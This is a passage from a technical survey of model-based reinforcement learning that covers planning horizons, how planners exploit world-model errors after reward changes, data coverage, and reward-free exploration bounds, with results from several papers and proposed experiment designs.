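Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, had already found that a planner with less data should use a shorter horizon. They fixed a reward and counted the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible transition function. When the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0, there is only one, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, assuming no ties. The count never falls as $\gamma$ rises, so a lower discount factor can restrict the planner to fewer policies. Unless every state offers the highest reward, the count eventually reaches at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With ten states and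 two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 policies that always take the same action in a given state.

Their bound has one term for each side of the trade-off. Suppose the engineer judges the result with discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ but plans with a smaller $\gamma$, and has $n$ recorded transitions for every state and action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-p$ the planner loses no more than

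$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}},$$

where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies counted above. The first term is the cost of neglecting later rewards and shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of errors in the model. It grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data, so the best $\gamma$ rises as data accumulate.

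Their tests on random problems, which Arumugam and colleagues later repeated, agreed with this. They also tested UCT, a planner that samples a tree of possible futures, with an accurate simulator. An intermediate search depth worked best, and the best depth increased with the number of sampled futures, so limited search has a similar effect to limited data.

Recent neural world models show a similar pattern. *HaM-World* (2026) reports tests of a CEM planner at different horizons with the same trained models. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual horizon of 6. The best horizons are close to the 11 steps computed above only by coincidence, because nobody measured $\delta$ for these models. Longer plans are also harder to search, so model error may not explain the whole decline.

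### What a free choice of reward adds

The count by Jiang and colleagues depends on a fixed reward. They note that if the reward could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every discount factor. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* similarly proves that in any environment, any policy is optimal under some reward. Applied to a world model, this means that some reward makes any given policy look best, even one that goes straight to the model's worst error.

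*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares transition models under one reward at a time. The following example also changes the reward. A planner chooses once between two actions. Action $a$ reaches a good state with a true probability of 0.5, but the world model predicts 0.6. Action $b$ reaches it with probability 0.7, which the model predicts correctly. The first reward is 1 for reaching the good state. The second adds 0.15 for choosing $a$.

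| Reward | Action | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good state only | $a$ | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Good state only | $b$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| With bonus for $a$ | $a$ | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| With bonus for $a$ | $b$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the first reward, $b$ is better than $a$ both in the model and in reality. A policy that picks $a$ with probability $q$, and $b$ otherwise, has a true return of $0.70 - 0.20q$ and a predicted return of $0.70 - 0.10q$, so both decline as $q$ rises. The model is wrong, but it ranks these policies in the correct order, so no amount of search over them could exploit its errors. With the bonus, the true return is $0.70 - 0.05q$ and the predicted return is $0.70 + 0.05q$. The model now ranks every pair of these policies in the wrong order, although its predictions of the next state have not changed.

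Any bonus between 0.10 and 0.20 has this effect, because $a$ is 0.10 behind in the model but 0.20 behind in reality. The same method works whenever a model has the wrong difference in return between two such choices. The reward need not be unusual, since an energy penalty of 0.15 on $b$ would also reverse the model's ranking. The loss here is only 0.05, and it could not exceed 0.10, the model's error in the difference. Over many steps, that error can be much larger.

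The safe horizon stays the same when the reward changes, because $\delta$ depends only on the transitions and the formula holds for every reward between 0 and 1. But $\delta$ is the largest error over all states and actions, including any that the training data never reached. If a model is completely wrong about one action in one state, then $\delta = 1$ and the safe horizon for $\varepsilon = 1$ is two steps, even if the model is nearly perfect everywhere else. A test on held-out transitions cannot rule out such an error.

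### Which errors are harmless under every reward

A wrong model could still lead to the right choices for all rewards. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, works out exactly when this happens in problems with finitely many states. Write $P_{s,a}$ for the list of true next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat P_{s,a}$ for the model's list. If the reward can be any function of the state and action, the two give the same optimal actions for every reward exactly when

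$$\hat P_{s,a} = \Big(P_{s,a} + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}\, e_s^{\mathsf T}(L - I)\Big)L^{-1}$$

for all states and actions, with a single invertible matrix $L$ whose rows each sum to one. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $e_s^{\mathsf T}(L-I)$ is row $s$ of $L-I$. The matrix converts the true value of each state into the value under the model. The model may therefore be wrong about how good the states are, as long as these errors cancel whenever the planner compares two actions.

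Model errors that are harmless for every reward are rare. With $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, a transition model has $mn(n-1)$ free parameters. Near a model with no zero probabilities, the harmless alternatives form a set of only $n(n-1)$ dimensions. With ten states and two actions, that is 90 dimensions out of 180. There is no particular reason for errors from a finite sample to fall inside the smaller set, so some reward will usually expose them.

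If the reward can also depend on the next state, any model error in a state with at least two actions changes the optimal action under some reward. Rewards that depend only on the current state expose fewer of these errors. In the bonus example, the model's ranking of the actions differed from the true one only because the action itself was rewarded. Rewarding only the good and bad states could not have caused this, because $b$ has the higher chance of reaching the good state both in the model and in reality.

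Batra's condition concerns only the optimal actions. A model that satisfies it could still rank two suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Such a model would count as exploitable, but it would not mislead a planner that always finds the optimum. Value equivalence, by contrast, requires correct value calculations only for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) works in the opposite direction, recovering a transition model from the behaviour of an agent trained on many goals. The recovered model's average error fell as the agent learned to perform well on average at longer goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some of them.

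### The data needed to serve any reward

With a model learned from enough data of the right kind, an agent can plan well for any reward chosen later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves this for finite problems. The agent first explores without seeing any reward, and can then compute near-optimal policies for arbitrarily many reward functions without returning to the environment.

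Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, establish how much exploration this takes when the transition probabilities may change from step to step. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an episode and $\eta$ the loss that the engineer will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes needed for small $\eta$ is

$$\frac{|S|^2|A|\,T^3}{\eta^2} \;\text{ for any later reward,} \qquad \frac{|S||A|\,T^3}{\eta^2} \;\text{ for a reward from a small class fixed in advance.}$$

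They prove that no method can improve on the first figure by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Leaving the reward unspecified therefore multiplies the amount of data needed by the number of states. Roughly, a known reward requires only certain averages over the next states to be accurate, while an unknown reward could depend on any of the individual probabilities.

The agent must also collect these data with a policy that spreads its visits over all the states and actions it can reach. Data from an agent pursuing one task do not meet this condition, however many episodes it runs.

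Neither figure applies directly to a robot, because its joint angles and velocities vary continuously, which makes $|S|$ infinite. The inevitability theorem and the safe horizon also assume finitely many states. A neural network can predict states it has never seen by generalising from similar ones, but these proofs do not cover how well it does so.

In practice, exploitation may be less widespread than the theorem allows. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes it as essentially unavoidable for imperfect models, but concentrated where the model is uncertain for lack of data. The paper cites earlier work for this and does not test it with a planner. Its experiments corrected models of small mazes using a program that imitated human judgements of which imagined sequence looked more realistic. Directing 1,600 of these judgements towards uncertain transitions raised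 accuracy in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the starting states were chosen uniformly. The better model still mispredicted almost 3% of transitions, and a new reward could lead a planner to them.

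## Experiments that change the reward and keep the model

Experiments can measure how much a reward change hurts performance with an actual learned world model, which the theorems do not give. The experimenter trains a model on one task, changes the reward and runs the search again. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this setting *task generalisation*, and uses *dynamics generalisation* for the setting where the reward stays the same and the environment changes.

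*A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Atkeson and Santamaría, 1997), an early test, compared learning with and without a model on a pendulum. The reward changed partway through, and the model helped with the new goal. A pendulum is an easy case because its state is only an angle and an angular velocity. Attempts to swing it up pass through many of the possible states, so a planner given a new reward can reach few states that are unfamiliar to the model.

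On harder systems, a planner can do badly after a reward swap for several reasons. If the predicted return of the chosen plan is far above its true return, the planner has probably exploited errors in the model. A low true return alone is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the new task may be difficult even with a perfect model, the search may be too short, or the model may predict too low a return for good plans. Studies that swap rewards mostly report only the true return.

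### Five simulated bodies

Lutter and colleagues measured both returns, though not after a swap. They used five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart, spin an object with a finger, catch a ball on a string in a cup, make a two-legged walker walk, and make a humanoid stand. For each task they trained a model-free agent, saved five snapshots of its policy during training, and recorded 500 episodes with them. The data therefore ranged from random to near-optimal movements, and totaled about one hour for the cart and five hours for the humanoid.

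Lutter and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on these records. Each network in a *deterministic* ensemble predicts a single next state and was trained to reduce its errors over several consecutive steps. Each network in a *stochastic* ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states and was trained on single steps. A CEM planner sampled 200 or 500 candidate sequences, planned 0.25 to 1.25 seconds ahead, and replanned 50 or 100 times a second. They tuned the planner on the true simulator and then kept its settings fixed, so the simulator score shows what the same search achieves without model error.

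On the first four tasks, both kinds of ensemble scored only slightly below the simulator. On the humanoid, every learned model failed.

They then compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward it obtained. With the true simulator, the prediction was rarely too high. With the learned models it was often too high, although the most common difference was zero on four of the five tasks. The exception was the humanoid, where the prediction was too high at almost every time step. Among the other four, the finger and the cup were the most prone to exploitation, and both involve collisions between moving bodies.

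In the cup task, the planner often tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted the collision correctly when Lutter and colleagues ran ordinary action sequences through it, but the planner found a sequence for which the model predicted that the ball would pass through. This is good evidence of exploitation, because the error appeared only when the planner searched for high reward.

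The planner caught the ball reliably only when the model predicted in coarser steps of about 1/25 of a second, even though its prediction error was about ten times as large as with steps of 1/50 of a second. Lutter and colleagues explain that the ball's exact path after a bounce hardly matters in this task, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup.

The humanoid's plans had it floating in mid-air. The model's predictions were obviously wrong even for ordinary action sequences not found by search, so the floating reflects both a bad model and a planner that selected the errors that most increased the predicted reward.

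In all of these tests, the planner pursued the same task as the agent that collected the data. Exploitation does not require a new reward, so a high predicted reward after a swap does not by itself show that the swap caused exploitation.

### Standing, walking and running

Lutter and colleagues also moved models between three walker tasks: standing, walking and running. They trained each model on data from one task, then had the planner use it for all three. The table gives the average score out of 1,000.

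| Model | Training data | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Standing | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Deterministic | Walking | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Deterministic | Running | 865 | 840 | 465 |
| Stochastic | Standing | 690 | 426 | 141 |
| Stochastic | Walking | 783 | 750 | 301 |
| Stochastic | Running | 669 | 328 | 158 |
| True simulator | None | 968 | 921 | 590 |

For the deterministic ensembles, most reward swaps lowered the score little or not at all. Switching from standing to walking, from running to standing or from running to walking lowered it by less than 4% compared with a model trained on the task itself. The model trained on walking did better at standing and running than the models trained on those tasks.

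The swap from standing to running did worst, scoring 15% below the model trained on running and 33% below the simulator. Lutter and colleagues explain that the standing data contain no fast movement, whereas the running data include upright postures. But the model trained on running was already 21% below the simulator, so the swap accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Scores also varied, with the middle 60% ranging from 344 to 446 after the swap and from 423 to 560 for the model trained on running.

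The stochastic ensembles transferred much less well. On walking, a model trained on standing scored 43% less than one trained on walking, and a model trained on running scored 56% less. For the deterministic ensembles, the drops were 2% and 3%. Both kinds of ensemble had the same data and the same planner, so whether a swap succeeds depends on how the model was trained as well as on what the data cover. Some of the stochastic models were poor even before a swap. For example, the one trained on running scored only 158 at running. The walker settings that Lutter and colleagues list are for the walking task, which may also have favoured the models trained on walking data.

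These scores show that performance was low but not why. Lutter and colleagues do not report predicted rewards for the transfers, which would distinguish between two explanations. The model trained on standing may have predicted a fast run that the walker could not carry out, in which case the predicted rewards would be high. Or it may have predicted fast movement so badly that no candidate had a high predicted reward.

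Another of their tests shows how a planner can fail for lack of data. They trained a model of the cart and pole only on random actions, which almost never bring the pole close to balancing. With this model, the planner could swing the pole up but could not keep it there. An engineer who swapped in a reward for balancing would see a similar failure, whether or not errors in the model made the plans look better than they were.

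### Reversing the direction of travel

Changing the reward from forward to backward movement is more severe than changing it from walking to standing, because forward runs may contain few of the movements needed to go backwards. It also nearly reverses the sign of the reward, so success at the old task provides little evidence about the movements the planner now selects.

Landolfi, Thomas and Ma (2019), in *A Model-based Approach for Sample-efficient Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on tasks where a body must match a target speed. The half-cheetah trained on speeds from 0 to 2 and was tested on −2 to 0. The four-legged "ant" trained on speeds from 0 to 3 and was tested on −3 to 0. For each new target, they trained a fresh policy inside the world model, at first without any new data. The policy then collected real experience in three rounds, or four according to the paper's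 appendix. Each round added 4,000 steps for the half-cheetah and 8,000 for the ant.

They compared the results with MAML, which learns an initial policy that adapts to a new task in a few updates. On the reversed tasks their method still had some advantage, which they attribute to training inside the model. This is a limited success because MAML had also trained only on forward speeds, so a policy can beat MAML even if the model predicts backward movement poorly.

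For comparison, Landolfi and colleagues also changed the environment by disabling one of the ant's legs, and kept the rewards for moving forwards or backwards. The average return was about 400, compared with about 1,000 for an intact ant. The model may not explain all of this drop, since an ant with three working legs may be slower however well it is controlled.

Their world model changed slightly after the swap, because the network continued to train on the old data while the policy learned. The policy therefore trained on a series of slightly different models and could not adapt to the errors of any single one. The experiment kept the old data fixed, but not the model. It also optimised a policy instead of searching for a new plan at each step, although a policy can exploit a model too, as the Doom controller did.

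In a separate experiment, Landolfi and colleagues chose training tasks using the predicted return minus the true return of the policy trained inside the model. They prioritized tasks with a large difference because they considered these tasks hard. For an ant that had to match a two-dimensional target velocity, this helped modestly with 20 training tasks and not at all with 30. Detecting exploitation requires the same difference, but they reported only its effect on learning, not its size for each reward.

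Hoang and Ngo (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, kept the world model and all the recorded data but discarded the old policy. They gave a simple mobile robot a new target position and allowed 6,000 new steps, in 15 rounds of 400. For a simulated snake and an ant, they reversed the speed term in the reward and allowed 40,000 new steps for the snake and 60,000 for the ant.

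Hoang and Ngo wanted to compare two ways of representing uncertainty about the environment, an ensemble of five networks and a Bayesian neural network from which they drew 20 models. Both kept learning from new data. The Bayesian version reached a good policy slightly faster on the reversed snake and did about as well as the ensemble on the reversed ant. They suggest that small prediction errors easily tip the ant into an unstable state. Each result is an average of only three runs.

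These experiments show how quickly an agent can adapt if it can keep collecting data. They are weaker evidence of whether the old model could support the new goal. When a policy exploits an error in the model, executing the policy produces data about that error, and the next round of training can correct it. A model that had learned little about moving backwards would improve in the same way. Hoang and Ngo did not report predicted returns, so we cannot tell from their results whether the policy exploited model errors.

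### Planning at once for a new task

Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, tested planning before and after new experience. The benchmark has 12 tasks for a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm, and the agent sees only camera images. The agent first explores for 2 million frames without a task reward and then has 100,000 frames to learn each task.

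The planning test used world models trained on data from Plan2Explore, with separately trained reward predictors for the tasks. The planner resembled CEM, but gave candidates with higher predicted returns more weight when it refitted its distribution. It drew 1,000 candidates per round and planned 15 steps ahead.

Planning without any practice on the task was "generally weak", although it did better than a Dreamer agent that had practised for 100,000 frames without first exploring. The same planner usually did much better after 100,000 frames of practice. The paper's main result is 93.59% of the performance of agents trained for 2 million frames on each task. That result also came after this practice, and from a system that combines planning with a learned policy and critic, so it does not show that the world model learned before practice is enough on its own for a new reward.

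Rajeswar and colleagues then checked how much practice had changed the world model. They took 30 runs of an expert policy on each task and compared the model's next-state predictions before and after practice. The more the predictions differed on a task, the worse the original model did relative to the updated one (correlation −0.62 across tasks). This suggests that the original model was missing information about good behaviour.

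The comparison cannot show exploitation, because it used states and actions chosen by an expert, not by the planner. A planner that exploits a model may visit states far from the expert's path. The search also contributed to the weak results. Even after practice, planning generally did worse than a learned policy, and Rajeswar and colleagues suggest that this matters most for the four-legged robot, which has many actions to control. With a horizon of 15 steps and no critic, the planner also ignores all rewards after the 15th step.

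More recently, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) changed the reward by hand in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*. They trained a version of Dreamer on a single task. Besides its latent state, the model predicts a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates in a grid, and the reward depends only on these properties. A user can move the goal by writing a new formula over them, and the agent then plans with tree search, without new data or training. They report that this method generalised strongly compared with purely neural models.

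This approach works only if the predicted properties are correct. If the training data give the agent's true position in only some parts of the grid, the network may assign those positions to other places as well. If the new goal is one of those positions, the planner can receive a predicted reward for going to the wrong place. Tamassia and colleagues warn of this failure and propose a penalty on overconfident predictions to reduce it. The failure's effect on returns would look like exploitation of faulty transitions, even if the model predicted every movement correctly.

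### A clean test

A clean test of reward swapping would use one model, two rewards and the same amount of search for each, and would compare predicted and true returns under both. Let $a_r$ be the plan with the highest predicted return that the planner finds under reward $r$. The gap to measure is

$$G(r) = \hat J_r(a_r) - J_r(a_r).$$

If $G(r_{\text{new}})$ is much larger than $G(r_{\text{old}})$, changing the reward has made the overestimate worse. The comparison is fair only if several other things stay the same.

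The world model must not be trained further, on either old or new data. Both rewards should be exact formulas over quantities that the model predicts, so that errors in a learned reward predictor do not enter the gap. The planner should start from the same set of saved states under both rewards, with the same horizon and number of candidates. Returns also need a common scale, since a gap of 50 means little without knowing how large the task's returns are. Dividing by the return that the same planner gets with the true simulator would provide that scale, as long as that return is positive and not close to zero.

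To measure the gap, the experimenter should execute each plan to the end without replanning. With replanning, the robot carries out only the first action of each plan, so the reward it collects can't be compared with any single prediction. A second set of runs with replanning would show how much the gap matters in normal use.

The experiment also needs plans that the planner did not select, as a control. The gap under the new reward can be large because the model overrates nearly every plan, or because the search picked out a few badly overrated ones. The earlier example, in which 1% of plans leave the data, is the second case. Under the new reward, the average gap is only 0.03 for a random plan but 1.90 for the best of 100 candidates. Under the old reward, the gap for the best of 100 is essentially zero. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates would show whether the gap grows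 as the planner searches more, and whether the true return starts to fall.

The other baseline is planning with the simulator. If the planner does badly with the simulator too, the task is too hard for this search, whatever the quality of the model. If it does well with the simulator and badly with the model, but the gap between predicted and true return is small, the model probably predicts too low a return for good plans, so performance is low without exploitation. If the gap is large but little true return is lost, the overestimate is mostly harmless.

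Testing one model under two rewards still cannot show whether a larger gap comes from the change of goal, because the new reward may be easier to exploit, as rewards that depend on collisions seem to be. A second model, trained on data from the new task and tested under both rewards, would help to settle this. If unfamiliarity is the cause, then under each reward the model trained for the other reward should have the larger gap.

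The walker experiment already has this crossed design, but it reports only true returns. Among the deterministic ensembles, the one trained on standing beat the one trained on running by 33 points at standing and lost to it by 70 points at running, as expected if familiarity matters. But when the models trained on walking and running were compared, the walking model was better at both tasks. Because the running data had produced a worse model overall, the 29-point loss in the swap from running to walking could be mistaken for an effect of changing the goal. Recording each plan's predicted return in the same experiment would also show the gaps between predicted and true returns.

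Testing a single new reward would also cover few of the goals an engineer might choose. According to *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, the evidence for transfer is strongest for a reward-free phase followed by one fixed reward. A broader test would keep the model frozen through a long series of rewards, including some chosen because their best plans lie far from the training data.

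## How the training data tie a world model to earlier goals

A reward can shape a world model even when the training loss does not include it, because most of the agent's training data come from behaviour that suited the task it was pursuing. The model is then accurate near that behaviour and extrapolates elsewhere.

With finitely many states, the average squared error used in training equals

$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\ell(s,a),$$

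where $\mu(s,a)$ is the share of recorded transitions in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, and $\ell(s,a)$ is the model's average squared error on those transitions. A squared error of 1 on 0.1% of the transitions adds no more to the loss than a squared error of 0.001 on all of them, so a network of limited size usually gains most from predicting common transitions well. If the agent never tried an action in some state, $\mu$ is zero there and every prediction gives the same loss. The old reward enters through $\mu$, because it influenced what the agent did.

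If the cart's records come only from runs to the left mark, they contain none of the three steps in the best plan for the right mark. The model may still predict those steps correctly, because a push has the same effect everywhere on the track and a network may learn this. But if the track had an unrecorded sticky stretch, the same generalization would produce wrong predictions there.

### Coverage for a given reward

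The same data can cover one reward well and another badly. Let $d_r(s,a)$ be the share of its time that the best behaviour under reward $r$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $N(s,a)$ be the number of recorded transitions for that pair. A simple measure of coverage is

$$\text{coverage}_m(r)=\sum_{s,a} d_r(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[N(s,a)\ge m],$$

which is the share of the new behaviour for which the data hold at least $m$ examples. For the cart's right-end reward it is zero, even with $m=1$.

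A stricter measure is the largest value of $d_r(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$. Suppose the new behaviour spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the data. The ratio for that pair is 100. A dataset of 10,000 transitions would contain about 10 examples of it, compared with about 1,000 if the new behaviour had generated the data.

Covering the best new behaviour is still not enough, because the planner may choose something else. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, prove a bound that includes both. Let $\pi^*_r$ be the policy that is truly best under $r$, and $\hat\pi_r$ the one with the highest predicted return. Write $\bar\delta(\pi)$ for the average amount of misplaced probability along the path that the model predicts for policy $\pi$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the latent state keeps all the relevant information,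 then

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\hat\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[\bar\delta(\pi^*_r)+\bar\delta(\hat\pi_r)\Big].$$

As in the earlier bounds, this one has two terms because the model may underestimate the return of the best policy and overestimate that of the chosen one. With $\gamma=0.9$, the highest possible return is 10. If both average errors are 0.001, the loss is at most 0.36. If the chosen policy visits states that the training data barely cover, and its average error is 0.05, the bound rises to about 9.2. That guarantees almost nothing, even though the data cover the best policy as well as before.

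### Data from one task

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, in which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues introduced Plan2Explore, includes a test of how useful data collected for one task are for learning others. A Dreamer agent collected camera images of the half-cheetah only while learning to run forward. The experimenters then used these data to train policies in imagination for running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The agent ran forward well, but on the three new tasks it did about as well as an agent with data from random actions. Plan2Explore, which had explored the same body without a task reward, did well on all four tasks.

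The single-task data probably caused the failure, but parts of the model other than the transition predictions may also have gone wrong. The reward for running backward is zero at every forward speed, so almost every recorded frame of forward running is labeled zero, and the reward predictor has few nonzero examples to learn from. Dreamer also trains its reward predictor jointly with the world model, so the old reward may have affected which details the latent state kept.

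The deterministic walker models of Lutter and colleagues lost much less performance after most reward swaps. The training data included clumsy early attempts as well as skilled movement, and standing, walking and running share many postures. An agent's old goal narrows the data less when they include attempts from before the agent became good at it.

A maze experiment in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* shows that missing data can lead to overestimates for several goals at once. Scott Jeen removed every leftward action from the data and asked agents to reach two places. The standard method overestimated the missing actions and reached neither place. A version that lowered the value of actions absent from the data reached both, so the remaining data contained enough information. In a related test, predicted values rose as the datasets became smaller and less varied, while the true returns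 stayed low. These agents learned a summary of long-run state visits instead of predicting one step at a time, so the result applies to planners only by analogy.

### Exploring where predictions disagree

Plan2Explore tries to avoid narrow data by rewarding the agent for reaching states that its model does not yet predict reliably. Alongside the world model, Sekar and colleagues train five small networks. Each one predicts the features of the next image, $\hat h_k$, from the current latent state and action. The exploration reward is the variance of the predictions,

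$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert \hat h_k(s,a)-\bar h(s,a)\rVert^2,\qquad K=5,$$

where $\bar h$ is their mean. The networks start from different random weights and see the data in different orders, so they disagree about unfamiliar inputs and converge as examples accumulate. Prediction error would be a worse guide in a partly random environment. No network can predict a coin toss, so the error stays high however many tosses the agent watches. But all five networks learn to predict the same average, and the disagreement goes away.

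The exploration policy trains on trajectories predicted by the world model, so it can seek out places that are likely to be unfamiliar before it has seen them. The half-cheetah's running score was 784 after exploration with the full method, but 9 after exploration with a version that looked only one step ahead.

Sekar and colleagues tested the agent on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite after 3.5 million steps of exploration. It then learned each task in imagination, with no further experience. The comparison agent, Dreamer, received the task reward throughout its own 3.5 million steps. Some of the scores were:

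| Task | Data from random actions | Plan2Explore | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, running | 1 | 784 | 889 |
| Hopper, hopping | 12 | 433 | 337 |
| Walker, walking | 766 | 911 | 966 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 130 | 183 | 921 |
| Reacher, easy | 229 | 531 | 544 |
| Reacher, hard | 4 | 67 | 438 |
| Finger, hard turning task | 464 | 271 | 436 |
| Average of all 20 tasks | 342 | 564 | 695 |

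Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score on average without seeing a reward during exploration, but results varied widely between tasks. Random actions were enough for a good score at walking with the walker, so success with that body is weak evidence for the exploration method. Exploration by disagreement helped only slightly on the four-legged robot, and it did worse than random data on the finger's hard turning task.

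Low scores do not always mean poor coverage. Plan2Explore scored 331 when the walker had to stand but 911 when it had to walk, which also requires being upright. Much of the shortfall in standing is probably due to something other than missing data, such as the training of the policy.

### What carries over to a new task

During exploration, an agent learns a policy and image features as well as a world model, and any of these may help with a new task. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the contribution of each in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*. They used a version of MuZero, which searches a tree of imagined futures and uses a learned policy to decide which branches to try. They compared it with a model-free agent they built with the same kind of network.

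During exploration, both agents received a curiosity reward equal to the error of a network trained to predict the output of another network, whose weights were random and fixed. These errors tend to be large for unfamiliar images. The experimenters then switched to a task reward and continued training, keeping some of the learned components and resetting others to random values.

They first used Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements such as collecting resources and making tools. Exploration lasted 150 million steps and training on the task lasted one million. The score below is a kind of average success rate that gives extra weight to rare achievements.

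| Exploration | Training on the task | Score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a model | With a model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With a model | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | With a model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With a model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Resetting the world model after exploration lowered performance, so the model contained useful knowledge. Resetting the exploration policy as well lowered performance further, so some of the benefit came from behavior the agent had learned by seeking novelty. A planner that keeps only the world model would lose that part of the benefit. Keeping or resetting the old estimates of reward and value made no visible difference.

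Changing the task in RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk, is closer to a pure change of reward because the objects and their physics stay the same. On its nine main tasks, prior exploration made learning faster but did not improve final performance. The benefit was clearest on harder tasks, such as lifting a ball.

Meta-World also uses a robot arm, but the test tasks involved objects that the agent had not encountered while exploring. On these tasks, prior exploration with a model gave only a small advantage over starting from scratch, and only for about the first 20 million frames. Walker and colleagues suggest that the agent needed knowledge of the new objects as well as of the arm.

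All three experiments allowed more training after the reward changed, because the team expected that resetting components without it would be catastrophic. The results therefore measure how much exploration speeds up learning. A frozen world model might do worse under the same rewards.

### Exploring for every reward

The mathematical work on reward-free exploration states what the data must contain to support any later reward. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, by Jin and colleagues, gives a procedure for finite problems:

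1. For each state and each time step, the agent gets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It learns policies that reach the state as often as possible, and tries random actions once there.
2. It collects data by repeatedly picking one of these policies at random and running it.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When a reward arrives, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

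The agent cannot visit every state often, because some are nearly unreachable under any policy. Jin and colleagues ignore a state at a given step if no policy reaches it with probability above $\eta/(2|S|T^2)$. As before, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\eta$ is the acceptable loss, though here only up to a constant factor. There are $|S|T$ combinations of state and step, and the agent can lose at most $T$ in reward when it reaches an ignored one, so ignoring them all lowers the expected reward by at most $\eta/2$. For 100 states, 10 steps and $\eta=0.5$, the threshold is one in 40,000.

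For the remaining states, the procedure guarantees that no policy visits any state-action pair more than $2|S||A|T$ times as often as it appears in the data. This bounds the ratio measure of coverage for all rewards at once.

The original procedure needs about $|S|^2|A|T^5/\eta^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors and lower-order terms. Jin and colleagues prove that every method needs at least about $|S|^2|A|T^2/\eta^2$. This lower bound is $|S|$ times the number of episodes needed when the reward is known from the start, as in Ridel and Cohen's later bounds.

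*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) shows that about $|S|^2|A|/\eta^2$ episodes are enough if the transition probabilities are the same at every step and the total reward is at most 1. This bound grows only logarithmically with the number of steps per episode.

A world model needs far less data to serve many rewards than to serve every possible reward. Zhang and colleagues cite a method whose data requirement grows as $|S||A|\log N$ for $N$ rewards. Allowing any reward replaces $\log N$ with an extra factor of $|S|$. For a million rewards, $\log N$ is about 14, which is roughly 700 times smaller than $|S|$ in a problem with 10,000 states.

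Even the full guarantee is less useful for some goals than for others. If the reward is 1 for reaching a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes, and 0 otherwise, the best possible return is at most one in a million. Every policy is then within the acceptable loss, including one that never reaches the state. An engineer who cares about that state has to make $\eta$ a million times smaller, which multiplies the required data by about a trillion.

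### Is curiosity another goal?

A curious agent also maximises a reward, but its data spread more widely than those of an agent rewarded for running. The reward for disagreement shrinks in places the agent has visited often, which pushes it elsewhere, whereas a reward for running keeps the agent running however well the model predicts it. Jin and colleagues' procedure consists of $|S|T$ separate goals. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) replaces these with a single measure of uncertainty that applies to every reward, and needs less data.

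Rigter and colleagues give a formal reason to explore by seeking errors. Let $\pi_{\text{exp}}$ be the policy with the largest average transition error along its predicted path. Neither policy in their earlier bound can have a larger average error than this one, so for every reward

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\hat\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar\delta(\pi_{\text{exp}}).$$

A model is safe for any reward if a search for its worst errors finds only small ones, provided that the search finds the true maximum and measures the true error. Plan2Explore can do neither exactly. Its five networks learn from the same data, so their predictions may agree and still be wrong. They also predict image features, so an event that barely changes the image may produce little exploration reward even if a later task depends on it.

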